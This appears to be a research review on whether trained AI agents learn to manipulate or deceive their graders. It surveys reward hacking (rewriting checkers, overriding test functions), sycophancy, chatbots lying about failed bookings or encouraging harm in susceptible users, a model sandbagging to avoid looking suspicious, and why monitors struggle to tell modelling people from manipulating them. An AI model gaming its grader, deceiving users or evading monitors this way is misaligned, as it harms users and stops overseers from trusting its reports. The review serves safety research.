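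Shah restated the point in terms of results and process. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, as when an engineer measures how much power a transistor uses. Feedback on the process requires judging whether the system reached its result sensibly. If there is no neat rule for judging this independently of humans, the feedback will contain a lot of information about the person who gives it, which the agent will learn. Garrabrant recognised this as his own claim and, for the moment, endorsed it. Shah provisionally accepted it for physics-like tasks, and later said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim because he hadn't appreciated the point.

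Developers could avoid the problem by telling human overseers to judge only results, or by replacing the overseers with an automated reward function that does the same. Shah pointed this out himself, but he and Garrabrant agreed that amplification would lose most of its appeal without feedback on the process.

### Mutual information

Garrabrant described what an agent picks up about people as *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, on average. In symbols,

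I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y.

Suppose an engineer is equally likely to enjoy or dislike explanations by analogy, which makes one bit of uncertainty. If the engineer passes on only a meter reading, the agent learns nothing about this taste, so the mutual information is zero. Now suppose the engineer approves or rejects a step that the agent explained by analogy, and the verdict matches the engineer's taste 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

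−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so a single verdict provides about 0.53 bits.

Shah guessed that feedback on the process would multiply a physics system's information about people by ten, a number he said he had made up, and would increase a sales or marketing system's by about 1%. The guesses are consistent if this oversight adds a roughly fixed amount of information. If a physics task conveys 1 unit of information about people and a marketing task conveys 900, adding 9 units multiplies the first by ten and raises the second by 1%. Garrabrant agreed that the added information was small for marketing, but he still felt that the oversight brought the system somewhat closer to manipulation.

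This agreement does not require a human source. A program that closely imitates the engineer's verdicts conveys nearly as much about the engineer as the engineer does, while a person who copies readings from a meter conveys almost nothing about people. In the discussion afterwards, Garrabrant said that amplification, as he understood it, should work about as well with "well-intentioned aliens" in place of the humans. An agent overseen by the aliens would presumably learn a good deal about aliens and little about how to manipulate people.

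Mutual information expresses this only roughly. A physics system and a physicist share a lot of information because both have information about physics, so Donald Hobson, a participant in the discussion, suggested excluding the shared information that physics and other background facts explain. Garrabrant didn't propose to calculate mutual information for a real system, and suspected that nobody had yet invented the concept he needed.

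### What an overseer can tell apart

In their 2019 essay, Kumar and Garrabrant used mutual information to explain a worry about audits. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If the system has learned what people approve of, the design may look good for that reason alone. They compared the second system to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of the material, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of knowledge. Avoiding human models doesn't fully remove the problem, because engineers who keep rejecting and debugging systems with bad-looking designs are slowly selecting for systems that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this selection pressure much weaker than the pressure inside training, which acts far more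 often.

By 2021 Garrabrant's main concern had become whether an overseer who examined a system's internal workings could tell modeling people from manipulating them, though he still thought that a system doing the first might slip into the second. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that is trying to manipulate its overseer from one that models its overseer for legitimate reasons.

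Suppose a system attempts manipulation in one task out of 1,000, and a monitor sounds an alarm whenever the system thinks about people. If the system designs transistors and thinks about people for innocent reasons in one other task out of 1,000, half of the alarms are real. If the system is a travel assistant, it has to think about its customer in every task, so the alarm sounds every time and is useless.

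This separation may be hard to maintain even for a system that works only on physics. Another participant objected that a system that reasons about agents in general could attack whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant agreed that this was already scary, though less so, and he wasn't sure that a very powerful system could do without such reasoning. As a compromise, a reader of the transcript suggested giving a system the social understanding of a five-year-old and unlimited skill at physical tasks. But five-year-olds can flatter and lie, so the limit might need to be stricter.

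Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that has good reasons to model people, but he was more optimistic about oversight and thought its benefits outweighed this drawback. Without feedback on its process, a system has to find its own way of reasoning, through something like evolution, and the result could be wild. He mostly accepted that ignorance of people would protect us from a system somewhat smarter than we are, because a treacherous turn requires a model of the people being deceived. But he was much more afraid of a vastly smarter system if nobody had overseen it. If it had goals, it might seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the world, including people, and it could learn very quickly. With oversight, people could at least hope to have given it the right aim by then.

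This seems to be Shah's best argument, because it implies that the agent's ignorance is only a temporary protection, while a good aim could last. It depends on overseers being able to recognise a good aim, which Garrabrant doubted. If they can't, feedback on the process teaches the agent about its overseers without making it much safer. Garrabrant concluded only that the two risks differ in kind and that far fewer people were working on systems without human models. He wasn't confident which risk was worse. Shah became slightly more interested in that work, but still wouldn't have put resources into it.

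### Models that know people before anyone grades them

In 2021 it was still an open question whether agents would learn about people from feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant had noted that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers of general-purpose agents now mostly start from language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The original dispute still applies to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor that Shah gave as an example of scientific work without human models.

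*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this early training as learning to simulate many characters, and later training as drawing out and refining one of them, the assistant. Anthropic's shorter account, *Persona selection model*, explains that predicting text accurately involves producing realistic dialogue and psychologically complex characters. A model therefore practises predicting people over a very wide range of inputs before it receives its first rating. Garrabrant had feared that amplification would give a model this sort of practice.

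In the illustration above, every system would start with the equivalent of several hundred units of information about people. Nine more from overseeing a physics task would then make little difference, and Shah's 1% would apply almost everywhere. The task still affects how much of this knowledge an agent uses, but whether the agent has it no longer depends on the task or the feedback source. An agent can still learn about its particular grader from feedback. A model learns from pretraining that people tend to like compliments, but it may need feedback to learn that one company's raters always give an extra mark for bullet points.

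A model may not even need feedback to learn about a well-known person. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names, email addresses and backgrounds of 280 supposed users before setting tasks unrelated to the user's identity. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude Sonnet 5 was 5 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Most shifts for other famous people in AI were much smaller.

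Written sources explain what Claude knows about Askell better than her own part in its training does. Of 24 models from six families, including the Chinese GLM and DeepSeek models, 22 reported lower confidence with her than with an ordinary user, although for some the difference could be chance, and she is unlikely to have graded them all. Part of the effect comes from her employer, since invented Anthropic employees produced a weaker version of it in many models. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts, and a change in confidence is not manipulation. They worry that it could be a precursor to manipulation, partly because some recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, almost never mention the user's identity in their reasoning.

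### Looking for the model of the user

Finding a network's internal model of a person would help an overseer distinguish honest modelling of people from manipulation. Researchers have often looked for such models with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2024 result by Chen and colleagues, whose probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only the wording of the users' messages did almost as well. The probes may therefore have picked up the wording instead of a model of the user, though such a model could still exist.

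Changing the internal activity and observing the effect is a better test. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two frozen copies of the same language model. One copy read a conversation. The other saw only a multiple-choice question about the user and a summary of 128 numbers extracted from the first copy's activity. The researchers trained the extraction until the second copy's answers matched those the model would give after reading the conversation. They could then edit the summary and put it back.

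In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the user's inferred intent from hostile to benign cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, even though the wording of the requests stayed the same. Random changes of the same size, and changes to the user's inferred gender, had much weaker effects. So this model's refusals depend on what it infers about the user as well as on the request. The edits weren't very precise, because changing one attribute also changed the model's answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average.

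Three separately trained models also represented their users in similar ways. After a single rotation to align two models' summaries, a summary from one changed the other's inference about the user to match in 53–54% of the cases where they had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. We would expect this if the models learned about people from similar writing, but all three had also been trained later as assistants, so the result can't separate the two influences. Holmov and colleagues chose the thirteen attributes in advance and did not include how easily the user could be persuaded.

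A model's ability to predict how a person will respond matters more for manipulation. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes testing this by having a model write the user's next message, since ordinary benchmarks stop at the assistant's answer.

### Human and automated graders inside a model

Models also seem to represent a human grader differently from an automated one. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* compared Qwen3.6-27B's internal activity on 270 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. The paper then added or subtracted the average difference while the model did other tasks. Steering towards the automated grader made the model more violent and power-seeking in text adventure games, while steering towards the human grader made it more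 deceptive and manipulative.

One of the researchers guessed that this is because deception can work on a person but hardly ever on a script. This would fit Garrabrant's worry well. In a control experiment, however, the researchers built the direction by comparing prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader, and pushing towards the human reduced deception.

The original prompts also mixed up who grades with what the grader rewards, because the script checked for correctness while the human judged overall quality. A commenter separated the two and found that both mattered. When the human and the machine rewarded the same thing, a measure of reward hacking was still 8 with the model pushed towards a human grader and 30 with it pushed towards a machine grader. A random direction gave 17 and 14. The idea of a human or machine grader therefore seems to affect this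 model's behaviour beyond what it implies about the reward. Some of that effect is probably a general association with people and machines, since a similar direction appeared in prompts that involved no grading. The commenter described these tests as rushed, and they cover one fairly small model.

*When are concealment features learned* reports the opposite for a deliberately deceptive test model from Anthropic. Across 2,250 responses, the model followed stated preferences equally whether they supposedly came from reward models or from other evaluators. *RL creates split personas* suggests how models might come to differ in this respect. The essay, which reports no new experiments, offers a framework in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context. Feedback would then teach a model fairly little about people and a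 lot about when to use what it has already learned.

Garrabrant's proposal to watch for any thought about humans can't work as he described it for a model trained on so much text about people. A version of it might still work for tasks near the transistor end of Shah's scale, if overseers look for the model using knowledge about people when the task doesn't require it. Højmark and colleagues recount such a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The task itself didn't require it to consider what a checker would find suspicious.

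## When influence over the source becomes learnable

An agent can know exactly what would sway its grader and still never learn to do it. For training to teach an agent to influence its source of feedback, five conditions must hold:

1. *Opportunity*: something the agent can do changes the source's signal.
2. *Exploration*: the agent tries that act during training, or tries something that generalises to it.
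3. *Payoff*: the act earns more than honest work on average, after failures and penalties.
4. *Credit*: the learning algorithm credits the gain to the act that caused it.
5. *Recognition*: if the act works on only some sources, the agent can tell which ones.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold, as the travel assistant shows:

| What fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Opportunity | The assistant often flatters its rater, but the rater is a program that reads only the booking reference. |
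| Exploration | Customers would give top marks to any reply containing a poem, but the assistant never writes one. |
| Payoff | Overwriting the score works one time in ten and otherwise earns nothing. |
| Credit | Lowering customers' expectations raises next month's ratings, but training credits each reply only with today's. |
| Recognition | One customer in fifty rewards flattery and the rest punish it, but their messages don't show who is who. |

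These conditions apply to learning from reward. An agent that already values reward for its own sake might work out how to influence the source of the reward without ever having tried to do so.

### Opportunity

What a feedback source reads and runs is a better guide to an agent's opportunity to influence it than whether the source is human. An assistant's words can affect a person's beliefs and mood, while many programs respond only to a few inputs. But programs that grade code often give the agent more opportunity, because they run what it wrote. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used programming problems in which the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own version, and the grader will run it. A person who sees only a booking reference offers far less opportunity than this grader does.

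### Exploration

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse a policy with one adjustable number θ(a) for each action a. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^θ(a), an arrangement called a *softmax*. If an agent makes a single choice and training uses the exact gradient, averaged over all possible actions, each step changes the number for action a by

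α · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where α is the step size, π(a) is the action's probability, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 2 for an influencing act and 1 for honest work. If it tries the act with probability 0.001, its average reward is 1.001, so a gradient step of size 1 raises the act's logit by 0.001 × (2 − 1.001), or about 0.001. If it tries the act half the time, its average reward is 1.5, and the same step raises the logit by 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25. Training therefore reinforces the act about 250 times as strongly in the second case, even though the difference in reward between the act and honest work is the same.

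An act that starts at a probability of 0.1% needs about 500 such steps to reach 50%, and the first 450 or so only raise it to 1%. An act that starts at one in a million needs about 500,000 steps to reach 50%.

An agent can take even longer to learn to influence its rater when honest work also earns a high reward. Mei and colleagues give an example in which three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose these are influencing the rater, good honest work and poor work. An agent that starts with 5% influence, 1% good work and 94% poor work soon settles on influence. If it starts with 1% influence and 5% good work instead, it shifts to good work first. It then moves to influence slowly, because influence earns only 0.1 more than good work. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradients eventually find the best action from any starting point, but a real training run may end long before that.

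Real training also has to estimate the gradient from sampled episodes. An act that occurs once in a million episodes appears in only about 1% of batches of 10,000 episodes, and the other 99% provide no evidence that the act increases reward.

When a rare act does turn up, training may reinforce it strongly. Deng and colleagues used a method that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 earns 2 and the others earn 1, the unusual answer scores about +3.9 and the others about −0.3 each. In a group of 64, the unusual answer scores about +7.9. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a rare act. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, which covered 325 training runs, sampling more answers per prompt could cause half the answers to exploit the grader earlier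 in training.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a direct test of how quickly a model learns rare acts. The company's researchers asked a small language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at first and in half of them after 18 training steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, and after 100 steps it was in 47.7% of stories and still rising.

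Prime Intellect's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that no level of rarity is safe and that rarity only slows the learning of an exploit. At a rate of 0.16%, almost one in five batches of 128 stories contains "Tuesday", which makes this a very different case from an act that occurs once in a million episodes.

How often a model exploits the grader before training also doesn't reliably predict when it will reach the halfway point. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher starting rate could take longer to get there, and that repeated runs of the same setup reached it at different times.

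### Learning the act from somewhere else

The agent doesn't have to discover the exact act by chance during reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or edit either file. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

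The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 worked solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models now learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its final answers. Llama 3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

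The examples also seem to have affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the checker to accept anything. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered how to cheat without examples changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

A suggestion in the prompt can have a similar effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit flawed coding tests unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. An agent with memory can also explore without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to find it, but once they cheated, they almost always cheated again.

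Human sources are probably more exposed to learned influence than programs are. Praise, agreement and a confident tone are common in the text that language models learn from, so an assistant will try them from the start, whereas rewriting a particular test file is a much more specific act. An automated judge that shares people's taste in prose will have the same weakness as a human. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some indirect support. It deliberately put biases into an automated reward and found that models tended to exploit biases about tone and wording early in training and a bias towards self-praise later.

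### Payoff

Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1, while an attempt to influence the source earns 2 when it works and 0 when it fails. If the attempt works half the time, it also averages 1. A penalty of 1 on one attempt in ten lowers that average to 0.9, and training then favours honest work.

The comparison also depends on how well the agent can do the honest task. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, code earned 0.5 for running and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the flawed check, so cheating could earn at most 3.5, the same as a correct solution. If a model's honest code always runs but is right only 20% of the time, it averages 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, far less than successful cheating. If it is right 95% of the time, it averages 3.35, and cheating has little advantage.

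This may explain why models that saw easy problems before hard ones began cheating earlier than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that once the hard problems arrived, correct answers were too rare to compete with cheating. With the same problems and grader, the orderings they chose using a simulator delayed the halfway point by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

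Prime Intellect found that a very easy task can also make a model learn a hidden reward faster. It combined a hidden reward for the word "silver" with visible rewards for following writing instructions. The word appeared in half the answers after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, after 47 when it was trivial, and after 77 when the model could improve at it gradually. If every answer already gets full marks for the visible task, only the hidden word can make one answer score higher than another.

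Penalties can backfire for a related reason. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the model learned to use the word more readily. The instruction made the visible task so hard that the model stopped improving at it, so most of the reward it could still gain came from the hidden reward.

A failed attempt to influence a person often does the agent little harm, since most customers will ignore an unnecessary compliment. A failed attempt to edit a test file may crash the program and earn no reward. But people can also punish manipulation that nobody foresaw, and may stay suspicious afterwards, whereas a program applies only the penalties its designers built in or that it learned. Neither kind of source is therefore consistently more rewarding to influence.

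### Credit and the two Xs

In iterated amplification, a model X learns to predict the answers of a human who has X's help. Garrabrant considered what would happen if a training process looked directly for a solution to the equation

X = Amplifyᴴ(X)

in which the model's answers match those of the human and model working together. The process could bring the two sides closer by changing the X on the left, so that the model predicts the human better. It could also change the X on the right, so that the model's help makes the human easier to predict. Garrabrant thought this second route would create an incentive to manipulate the human.

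Amplification adjusts only the left-hand X. At each step, it collects the human's answers, treats them as a fixed target, and moves the model towards them. The model's help still affects the human, but the update gives the model no credit for that effect.

A small example shows the difference. The human has to answer a yes-or-no question and first asks the model how likely the answer is to be yes. If the model says p, the human says yes with probability

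f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

so this human is easily swayed. The model's error is the squared difference between p and the human's final answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Its average is

(p − f(p))² + f(p) · (1 − f(p)).

The first part measures how wrong the model is about the human, and the second how unpredictable the human is.

If training treats the target as fixed, only the first part of the expression matters. Suppose the model predicts 0.6. The human then says yes 58% of the time, so training moves the prediction to 0.58. The human then says yes 56.4% of the time, and so on until both settle at 0.5. At that point the model is exactly right about the human, and its average error is 0.25. Minimising the whole expression would lead the model to predict 1. The human would then say yes 90% of the time, and the average error would fall to 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Predicting 0 would give the same error.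 In either case, the model would be less accurate about the human but would have made the human much easier to predict.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews research on predictions that affect what they predict. It describes two ways of reducing error: *learning*, which fits predictions to outcomes, and *steering*, which changes the outcomes. When the model above moves from 0.5 to 1, its error would rise from 0.25 to 0.50 if the human didn't react. The human's reaction lowers the error by 0.40, to 0.10, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

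Holding the target fixed doesn't guarantee a good result. Training settles at 0.5 in the example because the slope of the human's response, 0.8, is less than 1. If the human exaggerates the model's opinion, training may have two places to settle, one where the human nearly always says yes and one where they nearly always say no. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such places to echo chambers, since the data a model receives there never contradicts it. Garrabrant also suspected that after many rounds of amplification there might be some pressure through the right-hand X, though perhaps much less, and said he was confused about how to think about a moving target.

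Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider it safer to hold the target still because training then doesn't select fixed points by how easy they make prediction. The fixed point it reaches depends on where training started and on details of the method. They warn that designers can easily lose this protection. If designers train the same model with policy gradients and use its prediction score as the reward, the algorithm credits each answer with everything that follows from it, including the human's reaction. Saying 1 then earns a better score than saying 0.5, so training reinforces it. They see decoupled approval as a way to hold the feedback still within reinforcement learning.

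A program could replace the human in this example without changing the arithmetic. Even the permutation program, which computes 40 applications by querying the model for 20 and then 20 more, seems open to similar steering. A model that always answers "position 7" would make the program return "position 7", and would predict that result perfectly. It would still be wrong about single applications, which the program can look up. But a training process that adjusted both Xs could favour this constant answer while the true answers were too hard for the model. Whether training rewards steering therefore depends on how it assigns credit, even when the source is a simple program.

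### An outer loop that restores the incentive

Even if no training step gives a model credit for influencing the source, training can produce that influence when a second process selects among the trained models. Krueger and colleagues studied this using the concept of *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the learner doesn't respond to it.

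Besides their prediction problem, they built a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should defect, since it gets credit only for the present round. Cooperation is the undesirable behaviour here because it stands for any investment in future rewards, such as spending this week making a user easier to please next week.

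Myopic agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. When the researchers added the outer loop from their prediction task, which regularly replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, many agents learned to cooperate. The outer loop can favor cooperation without tracing a reward to the act that earned it, because it copies whole policies, and a policy that cooperated earlier tends to have a high score now. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made the problem worse.

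Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop evaluated only one round at a time. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperation is correlated with high scores. Q-learning showed a similar effect without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, from a starting point chosen to make this possible, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. It mostly received a reward of 0 for cooperating after it had cooperated, and −0.5 for defecting after it had defected. Cooperation could therefore look as good as defection, although defecting would have earned 0.5 more in any given round.

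*Context swapping*, the remedy they tested, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to its original level in most cases, but with ten learners and replacement at every step it still reached 20%.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service. The recommender could improve its predictions by changing what users liked or who the users were, since people who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With the outer loop, predictions improved sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically remained. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the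 incentive. The researchers had built the shifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can amplify them. Swapping probably failed because the audiences grew different, and a recommender that suited one no longer suited the next.

An agent is more likely to target people than scoring programs when influence takes time to raise its ratings. A customer remembers earlier conversations, changes their mind and may stop using the service, while a typical scoring program starts each episode in the same state. Scoring programs that learn from recent data can also be influenced over time. Myopia and decoupling can remove some of the credit for slow influence, but a company that keeps whichever model has the best ratings may restore it. When a lie raises the rating of the reply that contains it, credit is equally easy to assign whether the rating comes from a person or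 a program.

### Recognition

Suppose an influencing act works on only 2% of raters. It earns 2 when it works and 0 when it fails, and honest work earns 1. An agent that tries the act on everyone averages 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 and does far worse than an honest one. An agent that tries it only on the 2% averages

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 1.02

and gains 0.02 per episode over honest work.

The agent doesn't need to identify these raters perfectly. It gains from relying on a cue if the act works on more than half the raters who show it. Since the other raters outnumber the susceptible ones by 49 to 1, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among the susceptible. A cue that appears in 80% of susceptible raters and 1% of the others is enough, though the gain falls from 0.02 to about 0.006 per episode.

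Learning to use the cue can be slow. If 2% of raters are susceptible and the agent tries the act on 0.1% of them, a batch of 10,000 episodes contains a success only about 18% of the time. Until the agent can tell raters apart, it will also try the act on the other 98%, and those failures make it less likely to try the act on anyone. Training could therefore eliminate the act before the agent learns on whom it works. But the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did learn to target a susceptible 2% of simulated users.

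Recognizing which raters are susceptible matters much less when a failed attempt loses little reward. If immune raters still give 0.99, trying the act on everyone averages 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 1.01, which beats honest work even if the agent has no cue to tell raters apart. A failed compliment may often lose this little.

Whether a model can recognise a susceptible human rater depends on how that person gives feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that a model talking to a user can learn about the person who will rate it, but usually knows nothing about a paid annotator who reads the conversation afterwards. With such annotators, it can exploit only weaknesses common enough to raise its average rating across all of them. This protection disappears when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages can reveal what they are like.

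An agent graded by a single scoring program doesn't need to recognize its grader, because the program has the same flaws in every episode. If a company switches between fifty programs and only one has an exploitable bug, the agent has to recognize when that program is grading, as it does with the 2% of raters. It may be able to do this from the wording or format of the task.

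## What trained systems have done to human, simulated and automated graders

Experiments can show whether trained systems take the opportunities for manipulation that they have in theory. In most experiments, even those studying human feedback, a program supplied the reward because training uses more ratings than people can give. For each experiment, it therefore helps to ask separately what produced the training signal and whom the trained model misled.

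### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues, whose chatbots learned to lie about failed bookings, studied four kinds of conversation. Users asked for a booking, told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as theft or drug use, wondered whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The conversations were one or two exchanges long and started from about 128,000 different prompts.

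Most of the users were copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same small language model that the researchers were training. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on those with especially high or low ratings, using *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation*. This method learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. To measure harm, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label the chatbot's replies, and counted how often the undecided users went ahead with the harmful act.

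Harmful behaviour appeared in every setting. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use. The booking chatbot lied, acted as if the tool had never failed, or suggested the trip was a bad idea. The advice chatbot left out the risks of what the user was considering, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in much the same way.

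These experiments assumed that every user would reward the bad behaviour. That is plausible for a booking failure that no customer can see, but less so for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore wrote background notes that described some therapy users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were persuadable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so when the notes didn't mention gullibility, so it needed only some cue that distinguished the two groups.

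Standard tests mostly missed the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users they didn't change at all. Adding safety examples to the training made the tests more misleading, because the examples improved the chatbot's scores but did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

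Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The veto often reduced harm, though no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer customers away from booking instead, which the veto was worse at detecting. The agent in effect had a two-part grader, a persuadable user and a program that filtered out obvious harm, and it found behaviour that passed both.

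Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming", but in discussing earlier theory they also describe such behaviour as an expression of "feedback tampering", so they don't seem to distinguish sharply between the two. Their experiments provide little evidence about slow influence, because training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to produce more harm than training on short ones.

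The researchers used language models as users, so they assumed an answer to part of Shah's question, that a program can stand in for a person if it gives the ratings the person would give. The argument from identical signals supports this assumption. The chatbot's beliefs about who was rating it were probably realistic too, since the conversations presented the user as a person with a history and a character. But simulation can't show that real people give such ratings. The researchers chose their simulated users' weaknesses, and they admit that the setting with undecided users is unrealistic, because those users enjoy the harmful act and then rate the chatbot higher. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. They didn't test real users, partly because of the cost and partly because doing so could be unethical.

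### People who judge the answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did use real people, though only to judge the results. They trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. They then asked 35 hired readers and 10 engineering and computing students to say whether outputs from before and after training were correct. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten. Correctness barely improved, but people approved more of the outputs and accepted more of the wrong ones:

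| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a model of human judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a model of general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Participants spent at least as long on outputs from the trained models, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise. These models fabricated more convincing evidence for their answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests participants made up on the spot.

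None of these people gave ratings during training. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest available tests, which the researchers chose because a pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The automated verdict correlated at 0.59 with a participant's verdict, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two participants. So the experiment measured whether tricks learned against an automated grader also work on people with similar blind spots. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead, and when these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. The participants were just as fallible as before, so the difference seems to come from the signal.

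Other researchers often cited the study as a natural example of deception arising from ordinary training. A later reanalysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), undermines that interpretation. The training code had cut each text to 482 tokens (word fragments), although the average text was about 5,000 tokens long. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore rarely find the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the text, could not have recognised it.

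The critics reran one of the three settings with full texts, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they shortened the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, though it removed most of what the model could have gained from being right. The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where the code had cut about a third of the prompts. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward deception. Micah Carroll, who co-led the experiments with simulated users, advised them.

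*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply in which the original team says it withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, because real people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. The reply has some merit, since a person or program that hasn't read the text can reward only how convincing an answer sounds. But the participants in the human study did have the text, so the grader in training was even more limited than they were. The experiment looks like evidence about what happens when the grader can't recognise a good answer and the agent can't produce one, which is a much narrower finding than the original paper's title suggests.

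### The GPT-4o update

The best evidence from real users comes from an update that OpenAI released in late April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

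The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI published no comparison that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

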